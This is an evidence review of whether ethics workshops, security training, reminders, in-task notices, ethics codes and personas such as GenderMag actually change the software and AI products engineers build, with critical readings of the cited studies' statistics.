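None of the five episodes that Lange and colleagues describe in detail ends with a changed product or model. In perhaps the most promising one, a team complained that the exercises felt like a rigid checklist. The facilitators dropped the agenda and asked which technical challenge worried the team most. This brought out a conflict the team had been avoiding, between fairness and its plans for handling growth, and the team committed to revised objectives for the next development cycle. There is no record of whether the team met them.

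### Who judged the workshops

Lange and colleagues had no formal outcome measures. They also acknowledge that they have no systematic data on whether teams carried out their Responsibility Objectives or changed their habits for long. Facilitators were largely judging their own work, and the researchers say they cannot rule out self-serving bias. All of the authors worked for Google or Google DeepMind during at least part of the research, and the facilitators had the same employer as the participants. The researchers present the 24 failure modes as hypotheses for others to test.

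The account covers only teams that volunteered, which makes the failures more significant, since even engineers on these teams passed the problem to the legal department. In 2023, Lange and colleagues announced research to measure whether the programme changes ethical culture, but the 2026 account still lists controlled comparisons and long-term studies as future work.

Microsoft's Judgment Call is a card game for product teams. The cards give each player a stakeholder, an ethical principle and a star rating, and the player writes a review of the product from that stakeholder's point of view. The game takes much less preparation than a tailored scenario, but nobody supplies facts about the stakeholder, so the review can be no more accurate than the player's guess about them.

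There is little evidence for the game's effects. *Guidelines for Integrating Value Sensitive Design in Responsible AI Toolkits* (Sadek, Constantinides and colleagues, 2024) describes its purpose as fostering empathy, which counts as awareness at most on the scale used here. The paper also notes that nobody had yet explored how the form of such toolkits affects their users or the outcomes they produce. There appears to be no comparison of products built with and without the game.

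Sadek and colleagues ran four workshops on two other toolkits, one from Nokia and one from MIT, with 17 early-career AI researchers, nearly all of them students. They conclude that examples and open-ended prompts helped participants understand human values and empowered them to build those values into AI systems. But participants only brainstormed and matched values to cards, so the workshops could not show that they were able to build those values into systems.

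### Researchers who stay in the laboratory

A workshop lasts a day or two, but many of the decisions that shape a product come later. In Socio-Technical Integration Research (STIR), a social scientist or humanities scholar joins a laboratory for weeks or months and uses a set protocol to question its members about the choices they are making.

The method sorts changes in a laboratory's work, called modulations, by how aware people are of what drives them. *Enhancing translation capacities of COVID-19 researchers through interdisciplinary collaboration*, a recent study that used STIR, describes a sequence from de facto to reflexive to deliberate modulation. Suppose an engineer tests a speech recogniser on recordings of colleagues because they are at hand, without thinking about who is missing. This is de facto modulation, because an unnoticed assumption is shaping the work. The modulation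 becomes reflexive when the visiting scholar asks who is in the recordings and the engineer realises that nobody is over sixty. It becomes deliberate if the engineer then adds older speakers to the test.

Reflexive modulation is a change in awareness, while deliberate modulation can change an artefact such as the test set. There is better evidence of changes beyond awareness for STIR than for Google's workshops. Lange and colleagues cite studies from varied laboratories that documented changes in what practitioners did as well as in what they considered. They also cite a 2018 study in which Flipse and van de Loo observed modulations even in a compressed format.

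The embedded researchers usually record these changes themselves. They are close enough to see small decisions that a survey would miss, but they also have an interest in finding that their questions mattered. A modulation also need not be an improvement. *Integrating Value Considerations in the Decision Making for the Design of Biorefineries* points out that, unlike value-sensitive design (a method for building human values into technology), the approach does not explicitly aim to direct research towards a particular result. A laboratory could therefore record many deliberate modulations without making its product better for users.

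*Embedded Ethics in Practice* describes a similar arrangement in medical AI. Researchers accompany a project during development, give structured feedback to the engineers and medical staff, and agree with them how to adjust the project. This may make follow-through easier, because the person who notices a problem is still there when the team decides what to do about it. But success with either method would not show that role-play works, because neither is mainly perspective-taking. An outsider asks the questions, and in healthcare projects the outsider also gathers evidence.

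### Security workshops for developers

The closest thing to a before-and-after measurement of role-play comes from software security. In *Incorporating Software Security*, Weir, Becker and Blair (2022) tested three short workshops with 88 developers in eight organisations, ranging from a 20-person surveying company to a government department with 6,000 staff.

The first workshop is a game in which developers play product managers, who decide what a team works on. They choose among security improvements with different costs and then learn which attacks their choices stopped. Stopping every attack is virtually impossible, so they have to set priorities. In the second workshop, they consider who might do what bad thing to whom in their own project, then vote with coloured dots on which threats are most likely and which would do the most damage. In the third, they work out how to present the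 fixes as benefits to the organisation. The workshops take about five hours in total, and the organisations' own staff led them after an hour or two of training.

Engineers in ethics workshops usually play the people a product might harm, but in this exercise they play the person who can refuse to pay for a fix. Although this teaches them nothing about users, it prepares them to argue for time and money, which is the stage at which many concerns fail.

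Weir and colleagues interviewed some members of each group before the workshops and again about three months after the start. Two researchers then rated how far each group had adopted an activity, from 0 for no mention to 4 for use on every new project. Six of the eight groups got better at involving product managers in security decisions, and four of those improved notably. Four groups that did not assess threats before the workshops were doing so by the end.

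To avoid leading the participants, the interviewers had not asked directly about each activity, so the raters had to infer a good deal. The raters' agreement across twelve activities was at first only 0.18, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. After they discussed their differences and rated everything again, it rose to 0.46 across all twelve, and to 0.80 for the two activities reported in the 2022 paper. *A Passion for Security* (Weir, Becker and Blair, 2021) covers all twelve.

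Some of the changes were concrete. A university team added a security section to the template it uses when handing projects to clients. A web company created gold, silver and bronze security packages, with ten questions to help each client choose. The surveying company drew up a list of improvements and built them in when new clients wanted them. These are changes to artefacts, and in the last case to the product itself, though the only evidence for them is the participants' own account. The surveying company already had a plan from the workshop, but it acted on that plan because of a contract.

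Results also varied with who led the sessions. The four groups led by line managers rose by three levels on average in both activities, while the two led by developers rose by half a level. With so few groups, this could be chance, or the managers may have had the authority to introduce new habits. Having a product manager among the participants made almost no difference to how well groups involved product managers in security decisions. But in assessing threats, the four groups that included one rose by 2.3 levels on average, compared with one level for the other four.

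Weir and colleagues had no comparison groups. They used monthly follow-up sessions to identify and exclude changes with other causes, but acknowledge that they could not separate these exactly. They also say they have no evidence that the products became more secure. The study therefore provides self-reported evidence at the fourth level but none about released behaviour, even though researchers could count security outcomes such as known vulnerabilities.

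They also could not check whether the developers had imagined the right threats. They argue that a wrong risk assessment does much less harm than none. This is reasonable for security, where a needless precaution usually just wastes some effort. It is harder to accept for a safeguard meant for lonely teenagers, because a bad guess about what they want to hear could drive them away from help.

Other security sessions achieved less. Weir and colleagues cite a 2016 study by Türpe and colleagues in which a consultant showed a 37-member project the weaknesses in its software in a single session and workshop. The results were discouraging, mainly because the consultant offered few solutions. In a 2017 study by Poller and colleagues, consultants tried to teach a development group about the security problems in its product, but pressure to add features left the group no attention for those problems.

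### One year later

An earlier trial shows which effects of workshops can last. For *Interventions for Long Term Software Security*, Weir, Becker and colleagues ran about six hours of workshops over three months with three teams. One worked for a business software company of about 50 people, another was a tiny non-profit that trains young developers, and the third belonged to a multinational. The researchers interviewed participants before and after the workshops, and tried to interview each team's leader again about a year after the first ones.

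The business software team had not thought of its own customers as possible attackers until it considered another point of view. The customers compete with one another, so any of them might want to see another's data. One of the developers was soon working on checks to ensure that users could see only the data they were entitled to. This is probably the clearest case described here in which imagining somebody else's position led to a specific programming task.

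| Team | What it started | A year later |
|---|---|---|
| Business software company | An automatic check for components with known security flaws | Still a regular part of development |
| Business software company | Studying common web vulnerabilities one at a time | Dropped, because the team had no time to fix what it found |
| Business software company | A secret "saboteur" who planted flaws to test reviewers | Dropped, after colleagues took an honest mistake for sabotage |
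| Non-profit | Assessing threats for its current project | In regular use, and taught to new students |
| Multinational | Nothing attributable to the workshops | No reply |

The multinational's team already had good security practices, and its members said only that they talked about security more. At the software company, the check lasted because the developers had built it into the process that assembles their software, so it did not depend on anyone's enthusiasm. The two activities that lapsed were the team's own ideas and needed continuing effort from busy people. At Google, too, written commitments lasted longer than conversation, but an automatic check is more durable than a line in a planning document. The equivalent for a chatbot would be an automated test of how it answers lonely teenagers, which every new version must pass.

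Weir and colleagues concede that they can't be certain how far the teams put the techniques into practice, or that the code became more secure, although earlier in the paper they list among their contributions a proof that such workshops can bring long-term improvements in code security. Their evidence from a year later comes from interviews with one person in each of two teams. The leader of the non-profit, for example, said that the form for every code review now has a box to tick for security, but an interview can't establish whether reviewers look for security problems before they tick it.

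## Experiments with ethics codes, reminders and prompts

The workshop studies had no comparison groups, so they cannot show what the teams would have done without the workshops. Researchers have run controlled experiments on simpler interventions, such as a code of ethics, a reminder that data may be biased, a notice on the screen or an extra sentence in a task description. None of these asks engineers to imagine being somebody else, but like role-play, they are meant to improve the product by changing what people think about while building it. Most of the experiments examined what people built.

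### Eleven dilemmas and a code of ethics

The Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), a professional body, intends its code of ethics as a basis for ethical decisions. In *Does ACM's Code of Ethics Change Ethical Decision Making in Software Development?*, McNamara, Smith and Murphy-Hill (2018) tested the code on 63 software engineering students and 105 professional developers. Participants imagined that they had just joined a fictional company as lead developer. The researchers told about half of them that the company's culture rested on strong ethical standards. They told the rest that it rested on the ACM code, and showed them a short version with a link to the full text.

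Everyone then read 11 vignettes, each briefly describing a dilemma. The researchers adapted most of them from questions programmers had posted online. For each one, participants chose between two actions or said they were unsure. In one vignette, they could copy data to a personal hard drive to continue at home, or stay late at work. In another, modelled on Volkswagen's diesel scandal, they could agree to write software that cheats an official test.

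McNamara and colleagues found no statistically significant difference on any vignette between participants who saw the ethics code and those who did not, among either students or professionals. Leaving out two students who had barely looked at the code did not change this. Among the professionals, 21 of the 49 who saw the code were willing to write the cheating software, compared with 21 of the 56 who did not see it. Yet 100 of the 105 professionals thought ethical behaviour was definitely or probably important for success in an organisation.

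The study could easily have missed a moderate effect, though. With groups of 49 and 56 professionals, a single comparison has an 80% chance of detecting a difference only if that difference is about 27 percentage points. If the code had raised the share of professionals who chose the better action from 50% to 60%, the test would have detected the change about one time in six. For the smaller student groups, the difference would have had to be about 35 points to have the same 80% chance of detection. The actual chances were lower, because the researchers made 22 comparisons and rightly held each to a stricter standard.

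One result shows why the stricter standard was necessary. On a vignette about intellectual property, 71% of the professionals who saw the code chose the first action, against 50% of the others. A gap that large would occur by chance only about 3% of the time in a single comparison, but the chance of at least one such gap in 22 comparisons is more than 40%. Scoring each participant across all 11 vignettes might have been more informative, since an average over many decisions varies less by chance than any one decision.

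Participants in the control group had read that the company had strong ethical standards, so both groups received a general reminder about ethics. The experiment therefore tested what the text of the code adds to such a reminder, and it can't show whether the reminder itself has any effect.

Vignettes also have limits. They measure what people say they would do, and they offer two actions when a real engineer could usually find a third. More importantly for perspective-taking, they present a dilemma that has already been identified. At work, nobody tells an engineer that choosing a default setting is an ethical decision. If an exercise mainly helps people notice such decisions, a vignette will miss that benefit because the researcher has already pointed out the decision.

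Nineteen students mentioned the Volkswagen scandal when the researchers asked afterwards about news stories. None of them had been willing to write the cheating software, compared with 12 of the other 44 students (p = .013). From this more encouraging side-finding, McNamara and colleagues suggest that well-known cases might influence developers where an ethics code does not. But the researchers did not randomly assign students to know the story, and those who follow engineering scandals may be less willing to cheat anyway. The students who mentioned the scandal also knew how this dilemma had ended for Volkswagen, so they came close to knowing the right answer.

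### Four hundred engineers with the same task

*Biased Programmers?* (Cowgill, Dell'Acqua and colleagues, 2020) examined algorithms built by about 400 engineers. Most were students in a machine-learning bootcamp at a large research university, who did the task as graded homework. The researchers hired another 60 online as freelancers. Cowgill and Dell'Acqua (2019) had publicly registered a plan to use 200 freelancers, so the results depend more on students than they had intended.

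Each engineer built an algorithm to predict people's maths test scores from the kind of biographical details found on a job application. The engineers then applied their algorithms to 20,000 people who were not in the training data, producing about 8.2 million predictions in all. The researchers could check these predictions because they had the people's real scores from an international survey of adult skills.

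The researchers randomly assigned the engineers to four groups:

- The control group received a skewed sample of the survey, with a bias against women of the kind that arises when a company uses whatever data it has.
- The representative-data group received a sample without this problem.
- The reminder group received the skewed sample and a non-technical reminder that algorithms can be biased.
- The guidance group received the skewed sample, the same reminder, and a short, jargon-free paper on correcting for a skewed sample. Such corrections include giving more weight to under-represented people or generating artificial examples of them.

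Within every group, the researchers also randomised students' incentives, assigning them one of two accuracy thresholds for passing and one of two amounts of extra credit for the same improvement.

To test directly for discrimination, the researchers used each algorithm to predict scores for people who were identical except for their gender. If an algorithm predicts 270 for a man and 262 for a woman with the same details, the 8-point difference can only come from gender. An algorithm that doesn't use gender would pass this test, but it could still predict scores that are too low for women if it uses another detail that differs between men and women. Comparing its predictions with real scores can reveal that problem too.

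Skewed training data caused most of the bias. Engineers with representative data built less biased algorithms, and about a third of that benefit came from how they worked, which is also what workshops try to change. These engineers spent more hours on the task and responded more strongly to the incentives, probably because an hour's work achieves more with good data.

The researchers' four-page summary gives the direction of most effects but not their size, so it does not show how the effect of a reminder compares with that of better data.

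### How a reminder can improve accuracy but leave the bias

Cowgill and colleagues found that the reminder made the algorithms more accurate, mainly by reducing variance and not by reducing bias. Bias here is the average error, meaning how far predictions tend to miss in one direction. Variance measures how widely predictions scatter around their own average. Together they determine the mean squared error, a common measure of inaccuracy:

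mean squared error = bias² + variance.

Real data add a further error that no engineer can remove, because two people with the same biography can have different scores.

In the invented example below, four engineers predict the score of a woman who actually scored 260.

| Situation | Four predictions | Average | Bias² | Variance | Mean squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No intervention | 230, 240, 260, 270 | 250 | 100 | 250 | 350 |
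| Less variance, same bias | 240, 250, 250, 260 | 250 | 100 | 50 | 150 |
| No bias, same variance | 240, 250, 270, 280 | 260 | 0 | 250 | 250 |

Reducing the variance cuts the mean squared error by more than half, but the engineers still underrate the woman by 10 points on average. Removing the bias instead treats her more fairly but leaves a larger total error. The reminder mostly reduced variance, so a company that tracked only overall accuracy would count it as a success even though its algorithm still underrated women.

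It is unclear why a reminder about bias should reduce variance. The reminder may simply have made engineers more careful. A careful engineer holds back part of the training data and tests the model on it, which shows whether the model has learned accidents of the sample instead of general patterns. Fixing this problem reduces variance. But the held-back data are skewed in the same way as the rest, so a model can do well on this test and still be biased against women.

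Engineers who understood the technical guidance reduced bias, but most did not follow it, and the guidance group's algorithms ended up worse than the reminder group's. Cowgill and Dell'Acqua had anticipated in their registered plan that engineers might misunderstand, ignore or misapply the techniques. Correcting a skewed sample is hard because the engineer has to work out which groups are underrepresented and by how much. A clumsy correction can also increase variance by making the model depend heavily on data from a few people.

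The researchers assigned the groups at random, so the comparison between guidance and a simple reminder is fair. The comparison between engineers who understood the guidance and those who did not is weaker, because those who understood it may already have been better engineers. Teaching the method to the others might therefore not bring the same improvement.

### Who wrote the less biased code

Cowgill and colleagues found no evidence that female or minority engineers wrote less biased code. They also found no evidence that engineers who showed little bias on an implicit association test about gender and careers did so. The test uses reaction times to measure how readily people link the two. Companies sometimes hope that a more varied team will need fewer exercises because its members already see the product from different positions, and the study tested part of this idea.

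The evidence is thin for some groups, since only about 5% of the engineers, or around 20 people, were Black or Latino. But the result makes sense because an algorithm learns from its training data. A woman who trains one on data skewed against women will get skewed predictions too, unless she notices the problem and knows how to correct it. These findings are easy to misread, and VentureBeat had to correct both the headline and the text of its report on them.

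The researchers did find one advantage in combining the work of engineers from different groups. Prediction errors were correlated within demographic groups, particularly by gender. Two men's algorithms were more likely to make the same mistakes than a man's and a woman's, so averaging the predictions of a mixed pair improved accuracy more.

A short derivation shows why. Let e₁ and e₂ be the errors of two models, each with variance s², and let r be the correlation between them. The error of their averaged prediction is (e₁ + e₂)/2. Its variance is

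¼(s² + s² + 2rs²) = s²(1 + r)/2.

If r = 0.8, averaging reduces the variance by only a tenth, to 0.9s². If r = 0.2, it reduces the variance by four tenths, to 0.6s². In the example above, where the variance is 250, two similar engineers would reduce it to 225 and two dissimilar ones to 150. These correlations are illustrative.

Averaging does not reduce a bias that both models share. If each underrates a woman by 10 points, so does their average. The engineers must also build separate models and combine the results, so a mixed team that builds one model together, as teams usually do with a large language model, does not automatically get this benefit. The argument for mixed test teams is different, because it takes only one tester to find a fault.

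### Notices that appear during the work

A reminder at the start of a task is easy to forget by the time it matters. In *JupyterLab in Retrograde*, Harrison, Bryson and colleagues (2024) tested notices that appear while people are making the relevant choices. Retrograde is an add-on to JupyterLab, a program in which data scientists write and run code in small steps. It shows a notice when the data include a protected trait such as race, or a detail that closely tracks one. Other notices show patterns in missing data, groups for which a model performs worse, and small changes to an application that would reverse the model's decision.

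The researchers gave 51 data scientists about two hours to build a model that would approve or refuse loans without human oversight. The researchers had invented the data, in which 60% of white applicants but 13% of Black applicants had received loans, although the approval rule did not use race directly. They asked participants to work as carefully as they would in a real job and did not mention fairness in the instructions. Of the three groups of 17, one saw the notices while working, another saw them all near the end, and the third saw none.

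| Final models | Notices during the work | Notices near the end | No notices |
|---|---|---|---|
| Used race or gender | 5 of 17 | 11 of 17 | 12 of 17 |
| Used ZIP code, which can stand in for race | 8 of 17 | 11 of 17 | 9 of 17 |
| Average F1 score | 0.52 | 0.45 | 0.48 |
| Average F1 gap between racial groups | 0.19 | 0.23 | 0.33 |

The F1 score combines the share of a model's approvals that are correct and the share of qualified applicants it approves. A perfect score is 1. The racial gap is the difference between the highest and lowest scores among racial groups. Participants who saw notices built models with smaller racial gaps and little or no loss in overall performance.

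The timing of the notices seems to have affected whether participants used race and gender. Those who saw the notices near the end could still change their models, but most kept these traits. One explained that the notices "only popped up at the end". The groups differed much less in awareness than in behaviour. Ten participants who saw notices during the work described the use of race or gender as a problem, but so did eight who saw them near the end and seven who saw none. Many of them had already built their models around these traits by the time they thought about the problem.

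Harrison and colleagues warn that the groups are too small for reliable statistical comparisons. If the notices had no effect, a gap as large as 5 against 12 would occur by chance about 4% of the time, and the researchers also looked at many other outcomes. The improvement also depends on the measure. The racial gap in false positives (loans approved in error) averaged 0.16 both with notices during the work and with no notices. A model with race removed can still use ZIP code to similar effect.

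The notices gave information but few instructions, and many participants did not know what to do with it. Still, the participants who saw notices became more cautious. Among those who saw none, 47% would have been uncomfortable seeing their model in real use, compared with 65% of those who saw notices during the work and 76% of those who saw them near the end. In a company, this discomfort could help delay a bad release, though the experiment did not involve releasing any models.

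### Asking for secure passwords

Experiments on password storage show what happens when the person setting the task asks for what they want. If a website stores passwords as plain text, anyone who steals its database can read them all. A competent developer instead stores a hash, a scrambled version that is very hard to reverse, and adds a salt, a random string that gives identical passwords different hashes. Ready-made tools can do both.

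Naiakshina, Herzog and colleagues (2017), in *Why Do Developers Get Password Storage Wrong?*, gave 20 computer science students a working day to build the registration page of a social network. They told half the students to store passwords securely. The other half received no such instruction and stored the passwords as plain text. Some students understood security well but did not apply what they knew.

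The researchers later extended the experiment to 40 students and reported the results in *Deception Task Design in Developer Password Studies* (2018). Of the 20 students given the security instruction, 14 attempted a secure solution and 12 succeeded to some degree. Two of the 20 without the instruction attempted one, but both gave up and handed in insecure versions. However, 15 of the 28 students without a secure solution said they would have produced one for a real employer.

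Naiakshina, Danilova and colleagues (2019) checked this excuse in *If you want, I can store the encrypted password* by posing as a start-up and hiring freelance developers to do similar work. They offered some €100 and others €200, and asked only some of them for security. Of the 42 freelancers who submitted a first version, 13 of the 21 who had been asked for security stored the passwords securely, compared with 4 of the 21 who had not. Payment had no statistically significant effect, but the groups were too small to rule one out.

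When a freelancer submitted code that stored passwords in plain text, the researchers asked for secure storage. These freelancers took a median of about three hours to add it. Lack of time can't explain why so many had left it out, though some may have seen it as extra work, and one asked for another €20.

The researchers' definition of "secure" was lenient. Five of the 13 secure submissions from the group with the instruction used an outdated method called MD5 without a salt, and scored 1 out of 7 for quality. Only six scored 5 or 6. Eight freelancers used Base64, which rewrites text in another set of characters and is easy for anyone to reverse. Four of these had received the security instruction from the start, which suggests that people asked for security can try to provide it without knowing how.

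Good tools can make up for some of that. Half the students worked with Spring, a programming framework that includes a secure way to store passwords. Among the students who achieved some security, all but one of the Spring users scored 6 out of 7, while the others scored between 2 and 6. But Spring did not help the students who had no security instruction, because they had to choose to use the feature. In 2017, the researchers could not find a framework that stored passwords securely by default.

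An accident in the freelance study suggests that hinting at security is less effective than asking for it. The files the researchers sent to the first 17 freelancers already loaded two security libraries, which might have reminded them about security. But none of those who weren't explicitly asked for security produced a secure first version.

The study also shows how far people's accounts of their work can differ from the work itself. Thirty freelancers said they store passwords securely even when nobody asks, but 14 of them had submitted an insecure first version. *Do this! Do that!, And nothing will happen* (2021) similarly reports that developers who stored passwords insecurely believed they were following best practice. These gaps are a reason to be cautious about workshop studies that rely on what participants say they have changed.

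Warnings can also work after a mistake, if they appear in the right place. Naiakshina and colleagues cite an experiment by Gorski and colleagues with 53 users of GitHub, a code-sharing site. Gorski's team built a security warning, with advice, into a programming library, and 73% of the participants who received it improved their insecure code.

### General reminders and specific instructions

The password studies and Retrograde suggest that engineers are more likely to act on a specific problem when someone raises it during the task than when they merely know that it matters. In the Columbia experiment, however, the group given a general reminder built better algorithms than the group given detailed guidance.

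The results probably differed because the two kinds of instruction took very different amounts of work to follow. A developer can satisfy "store passwords securely" with a few lines of code from an existing library. The guidance in the Columbia experiment required engineers to learn a statistical method and adapt it to their data during a competitive assignment. An instruction probably works best when the engineer already has the means to carry it out. This explanation fits the results, but the experiments differ in too many other ways to prove it.

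Specific instructions also depend on somebody already knowing about the problem. Security specialists could ask for hashed passwords because they had seen what happens when thieves steal a database. Role-play could help before anyone has thought of a harm, provided that somebody then turns the concern into an instruction for the people doing the work.

For the chatbot that talks to lonely teenagers, the instruction "consider the needs of young users" is about as general as the statement that a company has strong ethical standards. A more useful instruction would describe a situation, such as a young user calling the chatbot their only friend, and include examples of good and bad replies. The staff who write the post-training examples would need to see this instruction while they write.

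The Columbia, Retrograde and password experiments provide evidence about artefacts, the fourth of the five levels, but they are an imperfect analogy for work on a language model. Each participant built a whole algorithm or feature and could change it directly, without having to persuade another department to retrain a model.

The experiments also did not test developers who leave much of the coding to an AI assistant. Cui, Demirer and colleagues (2025), in *The Effects of Generative AI on High-Skilled Work*, combined three randomised trials with 4,867 developers and found that access to a coding assistant increased the number of completed tasks by about 26%. They measured productivity, not whether the code was safer or fairer. Researchers could easily adapt the password experiment by giving developers with and without an assistant the same two task descriptions, one mentioning security and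 one not. This would show whether the assistant stores passwords securely without being asked, or whether users are still at risk when a developer forgets to ask.

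## Personas in product design

A persona is a description of a user that a team writes once and then tries to keep in mind throughout a project. Alan Cooper introduced personas to deal with the "elastic user". When a team hasn't agreed on who the user is, an engineer can picture an expert when defending a complicated feature and a beginner when arguing to cut one. A persona settles the user's goals, skills and interests in advance. According to *How Do Designers and User Experience Professionals Actually Perceive and Use Personas?* (Matthews, Judge and Whittaker, 2012), Cooper expected each design problem to need three to twelve personas.

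Cooper would build personas from limited information. Later advocates wanted rigorous user research, with documents linking each persona to the data behind it. A persona based on interviews records what a team learned by asking people. If the team works from assumptions instead, the persona is a written form of perspective-taking, though it looks the same on a poster.

### Personas in design meetings

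Designers can put a persona in a storyboard, judge a prototype from the persona's viewpoint, or cite it when they argue with managers over requirements, but they often do little of this. Blomquist and Arvola (2002) followed a design team for twelve weeks and reported that its two personas hung on the office walls but had a limited role in the work. Friess (2012) found in an ethnographic case study, *Personas and decision making in the design process*, that designers rarely used personas when making decisions.

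Matthews and colleagues interviewed ten designers and four user-experience professionals at a global technology company that had invested in personas. Most used the personas to explain users to others or to win support for a design they had already chosen. Five did not design with them. Six took only basic facts from them, such as the user's technical skill, and ignored the personal details. Only three used personas the way textbooks recommend.

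The designers complained that they could not see how user data had led to a particular persona, and that its personal details limited their designs in ways that did not come from real users. For example, a designer who reads that Marta, 71, likes gardening may start designing for gardeners. The designers wanted direct contact with users, or at least access to the research.

However, these were experienced designers with their own ways of learning about users. Cooper had meant personas for people without such training, so engineers might gain more from them. Two of the three enthusiasts came from a division that sent staff on a persona course and shared the research behind the personas on request. Part of the problem may therefore be how companies introduce personas.

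Even when a team uses a persona well, the product may not improve. Salminen, Guan and colleagues (2022) argue that researchers should spend less effort on creating personas and more on evaluating their use. They knew of no earlier study that had summarised how people verify the impact of personas. They also note that teams rarely use personas alone, which makes their effect hard to isolate.

### Abi, Pat and Tim

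The GenderMag (Gender Inclusiveness Magnifier) method makes personas harder to ignore by combining them with a cognitive walkthrough, in which evaluators go through a task one action at a time and predict whether a user would manage each action. The personas differ in five problem-solving styles, or ways of approaching unfamiliar software.

| Style | Abi | Pat | Tim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attitude to risk | Avoids it | Avoids it | Tolerates it |
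| Confidence with computers, compared with peers | Lower | Medium | Higher |
| Motivation | Getting a task done | Getting a task done | Enjoying the technology |
| Gathering information | Reads widely before acting | Reads widely before acting | Follows the first promising lead |
| Learning new software | Step by step | By trying things and reflecting | By trying things, sometimes to excess |

Teams can change a persona's age, job, photograph and pronouns to fit their product, but not its styles. Abi's styles are more common among women and Tim's among men. The method is based on the idea that a product that suits both Abi and Tim will also suit people whose styles fall between theirs.

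The team picks a task and a persona, then answers three questions as it goes:

- **Subgoal:** Would Abi think of doing this as a step towards the overall goal?
- **Before the action:** Would Abi know what to do here, and do it?
- **After the action:** Having done the right thing, would Abi realise it and see that the task was moving forward?

For each question, evaluators write down yes, no or maybe, with their reason and any of Abi's styles it involves. If they answer no or maybe because of one of these styles, they have found an "inclusivity bug", a flaw that disadvantages people with that style more than others.

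A walkthrough differs from a poster mainly in these written answers. They require somebody to commit to a prediction about a particular button, and a colleague can disagree with it. A team can look at a poster every day and agree that users matter without ever applying it to a button.

Hilderbrand, Perdriau and colleagues (2018), in *Engineering Gender-Inclusivity into Software*, worked with ten software teams, four at Oregon State University and six in companies, for nine months to three and a half years. The teams put Abi on posters and desks, and one person made colleagues wear "I am Abi" name tags during walkthroughs, but the teams found problems by answering the walkthrough questions. Seven members of one team checked 14 steps on a website for instructors and found problems at five. They had hoped to cover two tasks, but this took the whole session, so the team cut the group to three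 people. Five teams later used a quick version in ordinary design meetings, asking only the two questions about the action.

In one session, a team member with ten years' experience of watching users insisted that Abi would just start clicking. Some colleagues disagreed, because Abi learns step by step. Hilderbrand and colleagues think the team avoided a pitfall here, since Abi is meant to represent people whom developers tend to forget. But ten years of watching users is good evidence about some of them, and the team could have used it in a second walkthrough with Tim. Hilderbrand and colleagues also cite an earlier study in which two teams examined the same software. The team that knew its users found far more problems than the team that had never met them.

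### One step on an irrigation dashboard

*"Over-the-Hood" AI Inclusivity Bugs* (Anderson, Moussaoui and colleagues, 2025) studied three teams that applied GenderMag to their own AI products. One of them, Team Farm, was designing a dashboard to advise grape growers when to water each field. Its version of the Abi persona was a 49-year-old farm manager. The screen showed graphs of readings from soil sensors buried at different depths, and the team wanted the manager to use these graphs to make watering decisions.

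Team Farm doubted that Abi would form this subgoal. Nothing on the screen suggested that spending time on the graphs would lead to advice, and Abi does not like to risk wasting time, so the team recorded a problem and linked it to Abi's attitude to risk.

To fix a problem of this kind in a later version, the team added a blue rectangle to the graph. Pointing at the rectangle opened a note on when and how much to water. The team then checked its own fix by asking whether Abi would point at the rectangle. It decided that Abi would probably move the cursor, but not exactly onto a rectangle with no obvious meaning. So the team replaced the rectangle with an icon of a tap and a water drop, placed at the time the field would need watering, and added a dashed line to show the expected result. The third question would be whether Abi, after finding the note, would recognise it as the advice.

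The earlier experiments showed that imagining a stranger's view does not generally make people more accurate, but Team Farm's guess was much narrower than most role-play requires. The team needed to know only whether a cautious farm manager would point at a rectangle, not how one feels about computers, and they could find out by talking to a few growers for half an hour.

### What the three AI teams fixed

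The teams recorded 83 problems of six types.

| Problem for the user | Found | Fixed |
|---|---|---|
| Hard to tell what the AI's output means | 27 | 14 |
| No clear reason to look at the AI's information | 19 | 10 |
| Unclear what to do with the information | 12 | 8 |
| Unclear how the AI's inputs relate to its outputs | 9 | 7 |
| Too little detail | 9 | 4 |
| Unclear what has changed | 7 | 4 |
| **Total** | **83** | **47** |

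The table counts problems the teams predicted rather than failures users had. One or two researchers also took part in the sessions where teams looked for problems, but only observed while the teams chose fixes. The usual fixes were legends, labels, icons and tooltips.

The teams fixed 57% of the problems, which is encouraging, but they were small and controlled their own interfaces. What counted as a fix also varied. Team Game, a group of university computer scientists explaining how an AI plays an enlarged version of tic-tac-toe, sketched its 20 fixes. Team Farm made 19 in a PowerPoint prototype. Team Weather, whose tool predicts when frost will damage grapes, programmed 8 into its product. Only Team Weather's product was already in use, so at most 8 of the 47 fixes could have directly reached people who relied on the product.

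In the first five sessions, the teams found 54 problems but never considered that Abi might not believe the AI. Team Game noticed this when the researchers asked how to improve the method. Its members reasoned that when something goes wrong with ordinary software, either the user or the interface is at fault, but an AI product can also be wrong. They proposed splitting the walkthrough into two branches, one in which Abi believes the AI and one in which Abi doubts it.

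The researchers first put this split after the action, but Team Farm found it confusing and went back to the original questions. The researchers then moved it before the action, so that the team had to choose what Abi should do next in each case. Team Game decided that Abi would have no reason to review the AI's earlier moves if she believed it, but would want to find out what had gone wrong if she doubted it. Team Weather realized that its design took the grower's trust for granted ("The assumption is that you believe me," one member said). A grower who doubted the frost prediction had nothing to do next, because the interface offered no way to check it.

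Anderson and colleagues present the version with the earlier split as more effective for AI products. This is plausible, but the evidence is two sessions in which teams that already knew the method found 17 problems. The plainer lesson, similar to that of the password experiments, is that all three teams had imagined a cautious person with little confidence in computers, but none considered distrust during a walkthrough until the form included a question about it.

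### Testing one team's changes on users

Only Team Game's changes have a reported user test. Hamid, Moussaoui and colleagues recruited 69 people with no background in AI, most of them students at one university, for *Inclusive Design of AI's Explanations* (2024). Of them, 34 used the original prototype and 35 used the one with Team Game's changes. Everyone watched two AI players, blue and red, compete in three games. Participants predicted blue's moves, gave their reasons and looked for flaws in its play.

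The researchers turned the written answers into an understanding score. For example, participants earned 15 points for noticing that blue ignored its opponent's moves and lost 15 for saying that blue was learning. Each mention counted, so people who wrote more could score more. Team Game's leader, who had created the AI players, chose which statements counted and set limits on their points. The researchers tried four sets of points within those limits, and participants ranked in nearly the same order under all four.

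| Measure | Original | Changed | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average understanding score | 109.12 | 129.06 | .0489 one-tailed, about .098 two-tailed |
| Women's median score below men's by | 44 points | 24 points | None reported for the change |
| Average prediction error (lower is better) | 0.1133 | 0.1264 | .0889 |

People who saw the changed version scored about 18% higher on understanding, and the gender gap was 45% smaller. Women's average rose from 99.06 to 127.5, while men's rose by a smaller amount that could easily be chance. The most popular change let users point at a mark on a chart and see the AI's estimated chances of winning, losing or drawing from that square. Of the 35 people who had this feature, 26 mentioned it.

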